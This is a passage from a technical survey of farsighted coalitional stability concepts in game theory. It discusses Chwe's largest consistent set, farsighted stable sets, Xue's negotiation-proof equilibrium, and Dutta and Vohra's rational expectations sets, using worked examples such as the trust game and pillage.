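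The result also depends on how many choices player 2 has. Suppose player 2 could also make a partial return that leaves player 1 with 1 and player 2 with 2.5. If player 1 now trusts player 2 to make the full return, player 2 may switch to the partial one, and player 1 gains nothing. Under Chwe's definition, that possibility is enough to deter player 1 from trusting. Both original states with Not then belong to the LCS, along with Trust-Return and the partial return.

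### Cooperation in the Prisoners' Dilemma

Suzuki and Muto applied both farsighted concepts to the Prisoners' Dilemma, again letting the players revise their strategies publicly. If players can move only one at a time, the LCS and the unique FSS both consist of mutual cooperation and mutual defection. A player who abandons mutual cooperation gains at first, but the other player then defects too, and both end up worse off than before. Fear of this response keeps the players cooperating. Mutual defection is also stable because a player who cooperates alone loses, and the other has no reason to follow.

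If the players can also move together, only mutual cooperation remains in either set. Two players who are both defecting can switch to cooperation at the same time. The move is not binding, but a player who defects again can expect the other to defect too, after which both return to cooperation. The prospect of that response makes the joint move credible. Under CPNE, the joint move fails because the victim of a defection is not allowed to respond.

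The two concepts part ways when cooperation is a matter of degree. Suzuki and Muto let each player i choose a number sᵢ between 0 and 1, with payoffs

u₁ = 1 − s₁ + 4s₂ and u₂ = 1 − s₂ + 4s₁.

Full cooperation gives (4,4), full defection gives (1,1), and a player who fully defects while the other fully cooperates gets 5. Formally, sᵢ is the probability that player i cooperates. Suzuki and Muto treat the game as an approximation to one with many alternatives, since players normally observe actions, not probabilities, and they report similar results for games with finitely many alternatives.

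Either player can guarantee a payoff of 1 by not cooperating. The LCS contains every combination that gives both players at least this much, whether or not they can move together. Full defection is therefore back in the LCS. Suppose both players move from there to full cooperation. Player 2 might then reduce s₂ to 1/4, which gives player 2 a payoff of 4.75 and player 1 only 1. Player 1 would have gained nothing from the joint move, so this possible outcome deters it.

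With joint moves, an FSS is far more selective and contains essentially one combination, which lies on the efficient frontier. For example, s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 1/2 give payoffs of (2,4.5). At any other combination, at least one player gets less than they would here. That player can stop cooperating, or has already done so, and the other then prefers to stop as well. Once both have stopped, their payoffs are (1,1), and both gain by moving together to (2,4.5). This combination therefore indirectly dominates every other and is an FSS by itself. By the same argument, full cooperation is also an FSS by itself, and the theory does not determine which of the two the players will reach.

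Without joint moves there are infinitely many FSSs, and every combination that gives both players at least 1 belongs to at least one of them. Suzuki and Muto compare this to the folk theorem, the similarly permissive result for patient players in repeated games. They conclude that players need joint moves to exclude inefficient outcomes, but that these moves need not be binding. This conclusion holds for the FSS but not for the LCS, which keeps the inefficient outcomes with or without joint moves. These results assume that players can keep responding until nobody wants to move, whereas in a single simultaneous choice each would defect.

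### What the largest consistent set can exclude

Mauleon and Vannetelbosch describe the LCS as a weak concept that "rules out with confidence" but is less good at picking out an outcome. Chwe did not intend it to predict which stable state the players would reach. If a state is outside the LCS, some coalition can leave it and expect to gain whichever stable end follows. If a state is inside, each possible move has at least one stable end that could deter it, however unlikely that end may be.

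This is a good defence of a concept that is meant to be cautious, but we can be confident in what the LCS excludes only if the list of moves is right. In the trust game, it excludes the backward induction outcome because the players can keep revising their plans. Someone who used it to advise player 1 in the laboratory would confidently recommend handing over the money, even if the players there could not revise their plans.

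In some games the LCS excludes nothing. Béal and colleagues study games in which each coalition can secure a sum of money and divide it among its members. The states are the divisions of the total that give every player at least what they could secure alone. If there are at least four players and any two separate groups can secure more by merging, every such division is in the LCS. After a coalition moves, a chain of further moves can always leave one of its members with only what that member could secure alone. The chain involves a pair of players that excludes this member. This possible outcome deters the coalition from moving, whatever the initial division was. By contrast, most FSSs in these games contain a single division, but there are infinitely many FSSs.

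Ties cause a different problem, since an end deters a move even if it leaves a deviator only as well off as before. In an example from Mauleon and Vannetelbosch, player 1 can leave a state with payoffs (1,0,0) for one with (2,0,0). From there, player 2 can move play to (1,2,1), or players 1 and 3 can together move it to (3,0,1). Player 1 therefore ends with a payoff of 1 or 3 and cannot lose by moving. The first state is still in the LCS because player 1's payoff might end up at 1 again.

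Under their largest cautious consistent set, deviators must give positive probability to every end that the procedure has not yet ruled out. A move now fails only if some such assignment leaves at least one deviator with an expected payoff no higher than before. In the example, player 1 expects more than 1 under any such assignment, so the first state is no longer stable. Mauleon and Vannetelbosch apply the refinement to cartels and similar groups in which outsiders gain when others cooperate, smaller groups earn more per member, each member gains by leaving alone, and full cooperation is efficient. In these games, the LCS can contain many ways of dividing the players into groups, but the cautious set contains only the division that puts all players in one group. In other games, the cautious set can be empty even with finitely many states.

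The LCS can also depend on how indifferent players are treated. Chwe's definition requires every member of a moving coalition to gain, but a weaker rule would let a coalition move if nobody loses and somebody gains. Suppose player 1 can move from (1,1,0) to (2,0,0), and players 2 and 3 can then move together to (0,1,0). Player 3 gets 0 either way. Under Chwe's rule, player 3 will not join the second move, so player 1 can safely make the first, and the LCS consists of the second and third states. Under the weaker rule, player 3 will join and player 1 would end with 0, so player 1 stays put and the LCS consists of the first and third states. The trust game gives Trust-Return under both rules.

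## Deviations along the way: Xue's perfect foresight and negotiation-proof equilibrium

Indirect dominance requires only that each coalition on a chain prefer the final state to the one it leaves. If somebody has a better move partway along, play may never reach the end of the chain. Xue illustrates this in his thesis with two players and four states.

| State | Payoffs | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|
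| a | 6, 0 | Player 1 can move to b |
| b | 7, 4 | Player 2 can move to c; both together can move to d |
| c | 5, 10 | None |
| d | 10, 5 | None |

State d indirectly dominates a, because player 1 prefers 10 to 6 and both players prefer d to b. But at b, player 2 gets 10 by moving alone to c and only 5 by moving with player 1 to d. Player 1 would then end up with 5, and so does better by staying at a.

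The only FSS is {c, d}. It excludes a and predicts that play will move from a to d. The LCS is {a, c, d}, which rightly keeps a but allows a move from a to d. Xue traces both mistakes to indirect dominance, which compares two states without accounting for what could happen between them. A player with what he calls perfect foresight also considers the path to the final state.

### Two games that differ by one row

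Xue's 1999 paper makes the same point with strategy profiles. As before, player 1 chooses the row, player 2 chooses L or R, and player 3 chooses A or B. Player 1 can choose only U or D in the first game, and the second game adds M as a third row.

| | L and A | R and A | L and B | R and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| D | 0, 0, 1 | 2, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 4, 1 |
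| M (second game only) | 2, 0, 1 | 4, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 2, 0 |

In the first game, (U,L,A) and (D,R,B) are both strong Nash equilibria. But players 1 and 2 have good reason to leave (U,L,A). If they move together to (D,R,A), they still get 2 each, but player 3 falls from 2 to 0. Player 3 can then get 1 by switching to B, which gives players 1 and 2 payoffs of 3 and 4. Player 3 would rather go back to (U,L,A) but cannot do so alone, and the other two have no reason to help. The definition of strong Nash equilibrium doesn't account for this because it keeps player 3's strategy fixed at A when players 1 and 2 deviate.

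In the second game, player 1 does better at (D,R,A) by switching to M, which gives a payoff of 4, than by waiting for player 3, which gives 3. After the switch, player 3 gets 1 and would get 0 by moving to B, so player 3 stays at A and player 2 gets 0. If player 2 foresees this, the joint move never starts and payoffs stay at (2,2,2). Indirect dominance does not distinguish the two games, because the chain from (U,L,A) to (D,R,B) satisfies its definition in both.

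### Stable sets of paths

Xue therefore compares whole paths. A path is either a chain of moves of the kind used in indirect dominance or a single profile, where nobody moves.

Let α be a path that ends at a, and β a path that ends at b. Then β dominates α if some coalition S can move from a profile on α to a profile on β, and uᵢ(b) > uᵢ(a) for every member i of S. The coalition compares b with a, the outcome it would get by letting play continue, not with the profile where it leaves α. In the second game, player 1 compares a payoff of 4 with the 3 it would get after player 3 switches.

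As with earlier stable sets, a set Σ of paths is stable if no path in Σ dominates another path in Σ and every path outside Σ is dominated by some path in Σ.

If a path belongs to Σ, so does its continuation from any later point. Otherwise some path β in Σ would dominate that continuation, and the same deviation would make β dominate the whole path, which the first condition rules out. Players who start on a stable path therefore have no reason to abandon it later.

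In his thesis, Xue applies the same idea to abstract games under two attitudes to uncertainty, optimistic and conservative. A solution assigns to each state x a set σ(x) of paths that the players might follow from x. It excludes a path exactly when some coalition can leave it for a state z and prefers what σ(z) offers. An optimistic coalition leaves if at least one path in σ(z) ends better for all its members. A conservative coalition leaves only if σ(z) is nonempty and every path in σ(z) ends better for all its members. The optimistic version is equivalent to a stable set of paths.

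In the four-state example, the optimistic and conservative versions both predict that play stays at a. They differ when three roommates can keep changing partners, because somebody can always hope for a better pair. There, no optimistic solution exists, while the conservative solution allows every sequence of moves.

The theory is most relevant to this subject when the states are the decision points of a game tree. Xue assumes that players prefer any ending to an unfinished game, so every ending indirectly dominates the start, and both the LCS and the FSS allow play to finish anywhere. In the trust game, that means Not, Return or Keep. Xue's solution is defined on paths instead, and player 2 leaves any path that leads to Return, so the result is (1,1), as in backward induction. More generally, if the conservative solution on a finite tree has at least one path from every decision point, its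 paths are exactly those of the subgame-perfect equilibria.

### Negotiation-proof Nash equilibrium

Xue then applies stable paths to his model of open talks, in which coalitions announce new strategies and answer one another before everyone makes a final, simultaneous choice. The talks must end at a Nash equilibrium, but they may pass through profiles that are not equilibria. In the first game, for example, players 1 and 2 propose (D,R,A) only to make player 3 respond. Σ is now a stable set of the paths that end at Nash equilibria. A negotiation-proof Nash equilibrium (NPNE) is an equilibrium that belongs to Σ as a one-profile path. A joint deviation is credible under this concept if a stable path leads from it to an equilibrium that every deviator prefers.

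NPNE drops CPNE's nestedness restriction, so player 3 may answer players 1 and 2, and in Xue's earlier three-player example the agreement worth (2,2,1) survives. Dropping the restriction can also produce an agreement where CPNE finds none, as in this game:

| | L and A | R and A | L and B | R and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| D | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

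Players 1 and 2 can leave (U,L,A) for (D,R,A), where they get 3 each and neither wants to back out. They can also leave (D,R,B) for (U,L,B), which raises their payoffs from 1 to 2. So neither equilibrium is coalition-proof. But player 3 would respond to the first deviation by switching to B, which leaves everyone with 1. Players 1 and 2 foresee this, so they stay at (U,L,A), the only negotiation-proof Nash equilibrium. Xue proves that whenever a game has finitely many Nash equilibria and everyone weakly agrees on their ranking, negotiation leads to the best one.

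Foresight can also settle a choice between equilibria when one player is indifferent between them. In the two-player game with equilibrium payoffs (2,2) and (1,2), both equilibria are strong Nash. Player 1 can leave the (1,2) equilibrium by changing strategy alone, which at first gives both players 0. Player 2 then gains by switching too, so the negotiation ends at (2,2).

In the trust game, by contrast, negotiation cannot improve the outcome. Every Nash equilibrium gives (1,1), so NPNE does too. Chwe's LCS gave (2,2) on the same strategy profiles because it does not require the final agreement to be a Nash equilibrium.

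The definition excludes paths arbitrarily when two paths dominate each other. In the battle of the sexes, two players prefer different equilibria, with payoffs (2,1) and (1,2), and get nothing if they fail to coordinate. There are two stable sets, and each contains one equilibrium and excludes the other, even though the two equilibria dominate each other.

The second game above has the same problem. It has a stable set that makes all three pure equilibria negotiation-proof, as Xue says, but that set is not unique, as Xue also claims. From (M,R,A), player 2 can switch to L, hoping that players 1 and 2 will then move to (D,R,A) and player 3 to (D,R,B). That path dominates staying at (M,R,A), and staying dominates the path, since player 1 can return to (M,R,A) from (D,R,A). The second stable set consists of all the paths that end at (D,R,B). If the players believe in that set, players 1 and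 2 do leave (2,2,2).

Xue's weaker version removes this arbitrariness. It counts β as dominating α only if no sequence of dominations leads back from β to α. A weakly negotiation-proof equilibrium always exists in a finite game, and the set of them is unique. In the battle of the sexes both equilibria survive, and in the second game all three do. The first game still gives only (3,4,1), because nothing dominates player 3's switch from A to B. However, the weaker version gives less precise advice. In one of Xue's three-player games, three equilibria give (1,2,3), (2,3,1) and (3,1,2), and two players gain from each move to the next, including from the last back to the first. None is coalition-proof, but all three are weakly negotiation-proof, so the players learn only that talk will not settle which one to play.

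### Talks before and during a sequential game

Xue extends the weaker version to games with several moves and distinguishes two cases. In the first, the players talk openly before the game begins and never meet again. Each path is still a sequence of strategy profiles for the whole game, but it must now end at a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The order of moves matters only through this requirement.

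If a game has just one subgame-perfect equilibrium, the talks can end only there. The regulator game has just one, so the outcome is Ban-Not, as it is under PCPNE.

In the second case, the players also talk before every subgame. Xue defines the resulting renegotiation-proof equilibria recursively. In a one-stage game, they are the weakly negotiation-proof equilibria. In a longer game, Xue first discards every profile that is not renegotiation-proof in every later subgame, then looks for the weakly negotiation-proof equilibria among the profiles that remain. Every finite game has a renegotiation-proof equilibrium, and every such equilibrium is subgame-perfect. A PCPNE may not exist, since even a one-stage game may have no CPNE.

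Xue's example, which he takes from Bernheim and colleagues, is the following game played twice without discounting.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 5, 5 | 0, 6 | 0, 0 |
| M | 6, 0 | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose the players talk only at the start. They can agree to play (U,L) in the first round, then (M,C) if both kept to this and (D,R) otherwise. Keeping the agreement gives each player 5 + 4 = 9, while a player who deviates in the first round gets 6 + 2 = 8. Xue finds that this is the only weakly negotiation-proof equilibrium.

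If the players meet again between the rounds, they cancel the punishment, as they did under PCPNE in the game with actions C, D and P. A deviator would then get 6 + 4 = 10, so the players choose (M,C) in both rounds and each gets 8 in total.

Xue doubts, here as in infinitely repeated games, that a player who deviates can count on renegotiation, and the player may also dislike the risk. If q is the probability of renegotiation, the deviator expects 10q + 8(1 − q) = 8 + 2q, compared with 9 for keeping the agreement. Even a risk-neutral player will therefore keep the agreement when q is below 1/2. This usefully corrects theories in which players are certain to forgive each other, but it makes the prediction depend on q, which the description of the game does not specify.

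### When no path is stable

Perfect foresight can also give no answer. *Rationalizability for Social Environments* (Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch, 2004) examines a state x₀ with payoffs (0,0), from which player 1 can move to (2,1) and player 2 can move to (1,2). Neither player can move again afterwards.

Both players want to leave x₀, but no path from it is stable. If player 1 started to move, player 2 would interrupt to get a payoff of 2 instead of 1, and player 1 would interrupt player 2's move for the same reason. The set σ(x₀) is therefore empty in both the optimistic and the conservative version.

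Now add an earlier state with payoffs (−1,−1), from which player 1 can move to x₀. Player 1 would be better off even staying at x₀, and whichever move follows will give player 1 at least 1. But a coalition leaves a state only for a stable path it prefers, and no stable path starts at x₀. Player 1 therefore does not move under either version, and the worst state in the game counts as stable.

Xue had conceded the problem in his thesis, using almost the same example. He suggested that the solution should take account of what might happen when the players cannot agree on a path, and that his weaker dominance relation implicitly offers a way to do this. Applied literally, that relation does not help here. Player 2's move to (1,2) is final, so nothing dominates that outcome in return, and the outcome still excludes player 1's path to (2,1). The same is true with the players reversed.

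The theory can also exclude too little. Suppose x₀ gives (3,3), player 1 can move to (1,2), and player 2 can move to (2,1). Neither player should move, because the mover's payoff would fall from 3 to 1. But both the optimistic and conservative versions allow these moves as well as staying, because staying at x₀ does not count as a move that could interrupt the path. If staying does count, the optimistic version rules out both moves, while a conservative solution may still allow them.

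### Voting on each move

Herings and colleagues replace stable paths with a game in which players vote on coalitional moves. At each stage, each player accepts or rejects every available move that involves them. A move can happen only if every member of its coalition accepts it. If several moves have full agreement, a dummy player with no stake in the result decides which goes first. If no move has full agreement, the game ends at the current state. Otherwise, play continues from the new state, up to a fixed number of stages.

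In their solution, social rationalizability, players may expect different paths. Each player forms beliefs about the others' strategies and the dummy player's choice, and updates them as play unfolds. These beliefs must be cautious, meaning they give positive probability to every strategy still under consideration. The procedure deletes strategies that are not best replies to any such beliefs, then repeats this with those that remain. An outcome is socially rationalizable if the surviving strategies can lead to it when the maximum number of stages is very large.

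In the example with no stable path, each player says yes to their own move from x₀, and the dummy player decides between them if necessary, so both (2,1) and (1,2) are possible. At the earlier state, player 1 expects at least 1 from moving and gets −1 from staying, so player 1 moves. This first move is profitable no matter who acts first at x₀, so the theory does not have to specify who does.

Cautious beliefs also help when a later player is indifferent. Herings and colleagues describe four states in a row, with payoffs (1,1,0), (2,0,0), (0,0,0) and (0,1,0). Player 1 controls the first move, player 2 the second and player 3 the third. Chwe's LCS excludes the first state because player 3 gains nothing from the last move, so player 2 has no strict reason to make the second. But player 2 loses nothing by moving and might gain 1 if player 3 moves too. A cautious player 2 would therefore move,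 so player 1 foresees ending with 0 and stays at the first state.

Herings and colleagues prove that at least one outcome is always socially rationalizable. They also show that the concept satisfies a basic form of coalitional rationality, in which a coalition choosing among several alternatives can coordinate on one that is best for all its members.

These advantages come with considerable complexity. If m moves are available, a player who belongs to every coalition involved has 2ᵐ combinations of yes and no, and the dummy player has m! orders. With five moves, each such player has 32 combinations and the dummy player has 120 orders at a single stage. A strategy must specify a choice after every possible history, and the analyst must repeat the deletion of strategies for longer and longer games. This is easy to do by hand for the small examples but would not be for a negotiation among many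 coalitions.

The method also gives up some of the freedom that made abstract games attractive. Kimya (2020), in *Equilibrium coalitional behavior*, lists it among the approaches that build a noncooperative game on top of the abstract one. Chwe and Xue leave the negotiating procedure open, whereas Herings and colleagues have to specify simultaneous votes, a rule for conflicting agreements and a last stage. Their procedure favours no player in advance, since the dummy player may choose any order, but the original description of the game did not contain it.

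## Requiring later movers to choose their best option

Indirect dominance lets a coalition count on any later move that would leave the movers better off than staying put, even if another move would be better for them. Ray and Vohra use two games that differ only in player 2's payoffs to show the two mistakes this can cause.

| State | Possible moves | False-hope game | False-fear game |
|---|---|---|---|
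| a | Player 1 can move to b | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| b | Player 2 can move to c or d | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| c | None | 10, 10 | 10, 20 |
| d | None | 0, 20 | 0, 10 |

In the false-hope game, player 2 would move from b to d, which leaves player 1 with 0, so player 1 should stay at a. But the only farsighted stable set (FSS) is {c, d}, which excludes a. State c indirectly dominates a, because player 1 prefers 10 to 1 and player 2 prefers 10 to 0. Player 1 leaves a in the hope of a reply that player 2 has no reason to choose. The largest consistent set (LCS) is {a, c, d}, which rightly includes a.

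In the false-fear game, player 2 would move to c, so player 1 should leave a and end with 10. The FSS and the LCS are the same as before, but now the FSS is right. The LCS still includes a, because player 1 might stay there for fear that player 2 will choose d, even though d gives player 2 only half as much as c.

Each concept gets one game right by luck, since neither depends on which ending player 2 prefers. Both lack maximality, the requirement that a coalition take its best available move rather than any move that improves on staying put.

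Dutta and Vohra (2017), in *Rational expectations and farsighted stability*, point out a further problem that maximality alone does not solve, which is that two coalitions may move to the same state while expecting different things to happen there. In their example, player 1 can move from a to c, player 2 can move from b to c, and player 3 can move from c to d or e. We can let the payoffs be (1,1,0) at a and b, (0,0,0) at c, (0,2,1) at d and (2,0,1) at e.

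The FSS is {d, e}. It excludes a because player 1 hopes player 3 will move to e, and it excludes b because player 2 hopes player 3 will move to d. But player 3 can make only one of these moves, and is indifferent between them. The LCS includes both a and b because player 1 fears d and player 2 fears e. If everyone expected the same move from player 3, exactly one of a and b would be stable.

### One expectation for everyone

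Dutta and Vohra therefore assume that all players share a single expectation. For each state x, it specifies the next state f(x) and the coalition S(x) that moves there. If f(x) = x, nobody moves and x is stationary. From every state, the expected moves must reach a stationary state after finitely many steps. We write f\*(x) for the stationary state where play from x ends.

The expectation is rational if it meets three conditions:

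- **Internal stability:** if x is stationary and a coalition T can move from x to y, then uᵢ(f\*(y)) ≤ uᵢ(x) for at least one member i of T.
- **External stability:** if x is not stationary, every coalition that moves on the expected path from x strictly prefers the end of the path to the state it leaves.
- **Maximality:** if x is not stationary and S(x) could move to some other state y, then uᵢ(f\*(y)) ≤ uᵢ(f\*(x)) for at least one member i of S(x).

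The stationary states of a rational expectation form a rational expectations farsighted stable set (REFS). Under this concept, a joint deviation is credible if everyone expects the path after it to end at a state that all the deviators prefer.

In the false-hope game, everyone must expect player 2 to move from b to d, so the only REFS is {a, c, d}. In the false-fear game, they must expect a move to c, and the only REFS is {c, d}. The three-player game has two, {a, d, e} and {b, d, e}, depending on what everyone expects player 3 to do. The theory requires the players to share an expectation but does not determine which one.

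Maximality does not always bring the trust game back to (1,1). Suppose first that the states are the decision points and endings of the game tree, and that everyone prefers any ending to an unfinished game. After Trust, player 2's best move is Keep, so player 1 chooses Not. The REFS contains all three endings because nobody can leave an ending, but the expected path from the start leads to Not.

Now suppose the states are strategy profiles, which the players can keep revising. Dutta and Vohra prove that if all the states in a set give the same payoffs, the set is an REFS exactly when it is an FSS. Trust-Return, with payoffs (2,2), is an FSS by itself, so it is also an REFS. Keep is not player 2's best option here, because play would come back to Trust-Return. So requiring player 2 to choose the best option makes no difference unless player 1's move is final.

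### When another coalition may step in

Maximality compares only the moves that the expected coalition can make as a group. In Xue's four-state game, suppose everyone expects players 1 and 2 to move together from b to d. This expectation satisfies maximality because the pair has no other joint move from b. Player 1 therefore leaves a for b, although player 2 would get 10 by refusing and moving alone to c, instead of 5 at d.

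Dutta and Vohra's strong version corrects this by extending the maximality condition from S(x) to every coalition that can move from x and shares at least one member with S(x). A joint move needs the consent of everyone making it, so any member can refuse and act alone or with others. In Xue's game, player 2 will refuse to move to d, so everyone expects c and player 1 stays at a. The only strong REFS, or SREFS, is {a, c, d}. Kimya's equilibrium coalitional behavior, a complete plan of coalitional moves, supports the same final states as the SREFS.

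Sometimes no expectation meets the strong condition. In a variant of the five-coin game, everyone starts with nothing and each pair of players can impose one final division: (3,2,0) for players 1 and 2, (0,3,2) for players 2 and 3, and (2,0,3) for players 3 and 1. Whichever pair everyone expects to act, the member who would get two coins can get three by joining the player left out, who would then get two instead of none. An REFS exists because each pair has only one move, but an SREFS does not. Dutta and Vohra use an example with the same structure.

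Even under the strong version, a coalition cannot interrupt a move made entirely by players outside it. This resolves the example in which Xue's theory keeps player 1 at the worst state in the game because the two players would interrupt each other at the next state. In Dutta and Vohra's theory, everyone can expect player 1 to act at that next state, or everyone can expect player 2 to, and either expectation gives player 1 a reason to leave the worst state. However, the expectation also determines who acts first, and nothing in the game justifies that order.

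### An agreement between thieves

Dutta and Vohra apply their concepts to Jordan's model of pillage, in which players own shares of a fixed amount of wealth and a coalition can rob other players if it owns more than they do. Bystanders keep what they have. No further robbery is possible once one player owns everything or two players own half each.

Suppose four players each hold a quarter of the wealth. Players 1 and 2 can rob player 4 and split the proceeds, giving (3/8, 3/8, 1/4, 0), then rob player 3 and stop at (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0). Both would double their wealth, so this chain rules out the equal division under the FSS. It also passes the weaker maximality test, since players 1 and 2 can do no better as a pair.

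But after the first robbery, player 1 could rob player 3 alone, leaving player 1 with 5/8 and player 2 with 3/8. Player 1 could then rob player 2 and own everything. Player 2 has the same opportunity. Under strong maximality, everyone must therefore expect one of them to take everything, and the one who would lose has no reason to join the first robbery.

Three players could instead rob the fourth and own a third each. Two of them would then rob the other and stop at half each. The player robbed second would lose overall, and so would not join the first robbery. The equal division among four is therefore stable. The only SREFS consists of the divisions in which one player owns everything, two own half each or all four own a quarter each.

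Dutta and Vohra prove that, with more players, the divisions in which wealth is shared equally among 1, 2, 4, 8 or any other power of two form an SREFS. This is a persuasive use of strong maximality. The plan to stop at half each fails because a partner can do better alone after the first step, which is much the same reason that the buyer and seller's plan to trade under a ban fails.

### What a coalition can impose on outsiders

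A model may give a coalition more power than it could really have, even if the coalition chooses its best move. John Harsanyi's original farsighted theory let a coalition replace one division of the total with another if it could secure its own members' shares, so the coalition also decided how to divide the rest among the outsiders.

*The Farsighted Stable Set* (Ray and Vohra 2013, final version 2015) shows what can go wrong. In one of its examples, three players can earn 6 together, any two can earn 3, and a single player earns nothing. In Harsanyi's theory, the division (1,1,4) is a stable set by itself, while (2,2,2) belongs to no stable set. To get from (2,2,2) to (1,1,4), player 3 first leaves with nothing and assigns all 6 to player 1. Player 2 then assigns all 6 to player 3. Players 1 and 2 now have nothing, so they move to (1,1,4).

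Player 2 should not be able to take 6 from player 1 and give it to player 3. To prevent this, Ray and Vohra record in each state which coalitions exist as well as what everyone gets. A deviating coalition can divide what it can earn by itself in any way. A coalition with no members among the deviators keeps the same members and payoffs.

This reverses the result, and (2,2,2) is now a farsighted stable set by itself. From (1,1,4), for example, player 1 can leave. Players 2 and 3 then have 3 to share, so at least one of them has less than 2 and leaves too. All three now have nothing and can agree on (2,2,2). In general, a division is an FSS by itself if it is in the interior of the core, meaning that every smaller coalition gets strictly more than it could earn alone. Since every state in such an FSS gives the same payoffs, the set is also an SREFS.

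Chander (2015), in *An Infinitely Farsighted Stable Set*, objects that deviations may still lack credibility in both Harsanyi's theory and Ray and Vohra's version, though the detailed argument concerns Harsanyi's sets. The last coalition on a chain may accept less than it could earn by itself. For example, players 1 and 2 accept 1 each at (1,1,4), although they could divide 3 between themselves and get 1.5 each.

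This is a strong objection to Harsanyi's sets, but it has little force against (2,2,2) in the repaired theory. A pair that broke away would have only 3 to divide, but its members already get 4 between them. The objection matters more when a stable set contains several different payoffs, because a coalition may then pass up a stable outcome that all its members prefer.

Chander proposes that a deviation is credible if no other credible deviation defeats it, and lets deviators abandon their partners for outsiders. His example has two polluting firms and a laundry. All three together can earn $40,000. Firms 1 and 2 can earn $15,000 as a pair, firm 1 and the laundry $31,000, and firm 2 and the laundry $36,000. Suppose firm 2 and the laundry abandon a three-party agreement, with firm 2 taking $10,000 and the laundry $26,000. Firm 2 could then leave the laundry, offer firm 1 $4,000 and keep $11,000.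 But the laundry could offer firm 1 $5,000 and still keep $26,000. Firm 2's deal with firm 1 is therefore not credible, and its deal with the laundry stands.

Chander's definition also has a weakness. The payoffs must always add up to $40,000, so if the other two firms split $36,000, firm 1 gets $4,000, even though it can earn only $3,000 alone. This brings back some of the unrealism that Ray and Vohra wanted to remove.

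### Farsighted stable sets that already satisfy maximality

The false-hope game has endings that nobody can leave, but in negotiations over how to divide money, coalitions can usually move from any state to any other by breaking up and forming again. Vohra and Ray (2018), in *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set*, prove that many farsighted stable sets in such negotiations satisfy maximality without any change to the definition.

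Their test is stricter than Dutta and Vohra's. Under absolute maximality, no coalition can do better by stepping in at any point, even if none of its members belongs to the coalition that everyone expects to move. The expected moves may depend on the whole history of play. An FSS passes the test if it has two properties:

- **Property A:** if player j gets more at a stable state b than at a stable state a, some stable state gives j no more than a does and gives every other player at least as much as b does.
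- **Property B:** no coalition that exists at one stable state gives all its members more there than they get at another stable state.

Property A means that the others can deny player j the gain from a deviation without giving up anything themselves. If all the states in a set give the same payoffs, both properties hold because nobody prefers one stable state to another. Property A alone guarantees ordinary maximality.

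A voting game shows what can happen without Property A. Four players divide one unit. Player 4 needs one partner to win, and the other three can win together. One FSS contains four divisions. In one, players 1, 2 and 3 get a third each. In each of the other three, player 4 gets two thirds and a different partner gets a third.

Suppose all four players have formed a coalition with the division (0, 0, 0.36, 0.64). Player 4 is expected to form a pair with player 1 or player 2 next, which would leave player 3 with nothing. But player 3 can leave first, and if the other three share the 0.36 equally, player 4 then has 0.76, more than any stable division offers. Player 4 therefore has no reason to move, and the only way back to a stable division is for players 1, 2 and 3 to take a third each. Because player 3 gains by leaving first, this FSS is not absolutely maximal. It is still strongly maximal,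 because player 3 does not belong to the expected pair.

Vohra and Ray's positive result depends on letting expectations vary with history. They illustrate this with a veto game in which player 1 and at least one other player must agree on how to divide one unit. Each FSS fixes player 1's share, say at 0.6, and contains every division of the remaining 0.4 between players 2 and 3.

If player 1 has more than 0.6, players 2 and 3 can walk out, which leaves everyone with nothing, and then agree with player 1 on a stable division that gives both of them more than before. From (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), they might end at (0.6, 0.25, 0.15). But from (0.65, 0.3, 0.05), player 2 would not walk out for 0.25, so the final division would have to be something like (0.6, 0.32, 0.08). Everyone has nothing after the walkout in both cases, so the division they then agree on must depend on the one they started from.

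Dutta and Vohra do not allow this, so none of these FSSs is an REFS. They construct an SREFS with just three divisions, for example (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.2). The two theories therefore give very different results for a simple committee, and the difference comes from memory rather than maximality.

### Expectations that depend on the past

People often do remember who broke an agreement. Dutta and Vartiainen (2020), in *Coalition formation and history dependence*, keep Dutta and Vohra's three conditions but let the expected move depend on the earlier states and on which coalitions moved. In their example, three players get 3 each at state a. Any two can move to b, where everyone gets 0. From b, any two can move to an ending that gives them 4 each and the third player 0.

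Without memory, everyone expects a particular pair to act at b. That pair would also want to leave a, so a cannot be stable. With memory, the pair that players expect to act can depend on who left a. If players 1 and 2 leave a, players 2 and 3 then form a pair and player 1 gets nothing, so player 1 refuses to join the deviation. The players can deter every other pair in the same way, so (3,3,3) is stable.

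The punishment is credible because players 2 and 3 get 4 each from carrying it out, the most they can get in the game. Players with memory still cannot threaten moves that would hurt them. To show this, Dutta and Vartiainen add a starting state with payoffs (1, 1, −0.25), from which player 3 can move to b. They also add an ending with payoffs (1, 1, −0.5), which players 1 and 2 can choose from b. The LCS includes the starting state because player 3 might fear ending with −0.5. But players 1 and 2 would never choose that ending when they could get 4 each from b, so player 3 can expect at least 0 and should move.

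More generally, every history-dependent REFS lies inside the LCS, including Dutta and Vohra's sets, which are a special case. One can therefore see maximality with memory as a way to keep only the threats in Chwe's theory that someone would want to carry out.

Memory also helps ensure that a solution exists. No REFS exists when Ann, Bella and Carol choose roommates. In *Dynamic coalitional equilibrium*, Vartiainen (2011) solves a game with this structure by treating the same pair in two ways, depending on how it formed.

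Suppose Ann and Bella have settled on sharing. Bella does not move in with Carol because everyone expects that Carol would then leave her for Ann, and that Carol and Ann would settle. Both would gain by moving in together. In the LCS, the mere possibility that Carol would leave is enough to deter Bella. If Bella and Carol had started out as a settled pair, everyone would expect them to stay together. The same rule can make any of the three pairs stable.

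Vartiainen proves that every game with finitely many states has a process of this kind, which always reaches a final outcome without randomising. Dutta and Vartiainen prove the corresponding result for the history-dependent REFS. Some infinite games have no such process. For example, if a single player can keep halving the distance to an ideal point, every state is worse than the next, so play never ends.

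These theorems mean that maximality can be applied to any finite negotiation, but its predictions can be vague. For example, all three pairs of roommates are stable, as in the LCS. On an ordinary game tree, such as the trust game's, memory adds nothing because only one history leads to each decision point.

### When payoffs arrive over time

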